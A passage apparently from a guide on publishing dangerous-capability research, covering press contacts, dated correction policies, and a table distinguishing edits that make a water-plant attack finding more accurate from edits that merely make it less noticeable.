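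The team should also name a contact who will be available that week and knows what not to discuss. The contact should reply even when declining a request. "We can't give you the logs, but an independent evaluator has read them and you can call her" is far better than the silence BleepingComputer got. Reporters may also call officials for comment, so the team should send those officials the summary beforehand. The government objected to the botulinum paper late, and only after a reporter had been in touch.

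Authors should decide how they will handle corrections before they need any. Anthropic corrected its request rate the day after publication, with a dated note at the foot of the page giving both the wrong and the right wording. This is a good model for a small error. If an error affects the main finding, the note belongs at the top, and the authors should email everyone they know has repeated the mistake, since few of those people will return to the page. A short policy could read:

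> We will answer reports of errors within five working days. We will date every correction and state what has changed. If a correction affects our main finding, we will put it above the abstract and tell the journalists who covered the paper. If a passage turns out to be hazardous, we will remove it first, then explain as much as we safely can.

### Whether writing to avoid backlash weakens warnings

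Some researchers worry that this care will make a warning easy to ignore. An official who receives dozens of warnings a week may read only the frightening ones. If the danger is catastrophic, exaggerating a warning might also seem a smaller mistake than writing one that nobody reads.

Two cases offer modest evidence against this. The House committee described Anthropic's case as only partially autonomous and still called a hearing. The press release on mirror bacteria described any threat as "not imminent", and one of the authors, Michael Kay, explained in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that they didn't have enough information to estimate the risk definitively. Researchers still stopped the work. But we don't hear about the careful warnings that nobody noticed, and the committee may have taken an interest only because Anthropic's title was so dramatic.

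The worry is justified when authors edit out of fear, because their edits may make a claim less noticeable without making it more accurate.

| Change to the water-plant draft | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Attacks on water supplies" becomes "break-ins at a simulated plant with no operators" | Makes the claim more accurate |
| "Cut off a town's water" becomes "cause adverse operational outcomes" | Makes it less noticeable |
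| "Gangs will be able to" becomes "we estimate a 15% chance by the end of 2028" | Makes it more accurate, because the new claim can turn out to be wrong |
| "Gangs will be able to" becomes "gangs could potentially" | Makes it less noticeable, because almost nothing could disprove it |
| The forecast moves out of the results into its own section | Makes it more accurate |
| The finding that the safeguards failed moves from the abstract to an appendix | Makes it less noticeable |

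When authors aren't sure which kind of edit they are making, they can ask whether they would still make it if they knew nobody would criticise the paper. The team would still mention the missing operators but would have no reason to write "adverse operational outcomes".

Authors sometimes want a passage to attract less attention because intruders may read it. They should decide this with the hazard reviewer and record the decision like any other restriction.

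Accurate wording can be blunt. The team can describe the 15% chance as "about one in seven" in the first line of its press summary, next to the specialists' lower estimates. It can also send the summary directly to the water companies, whose managers need to know about manual control whether or not newspapers cover the research.
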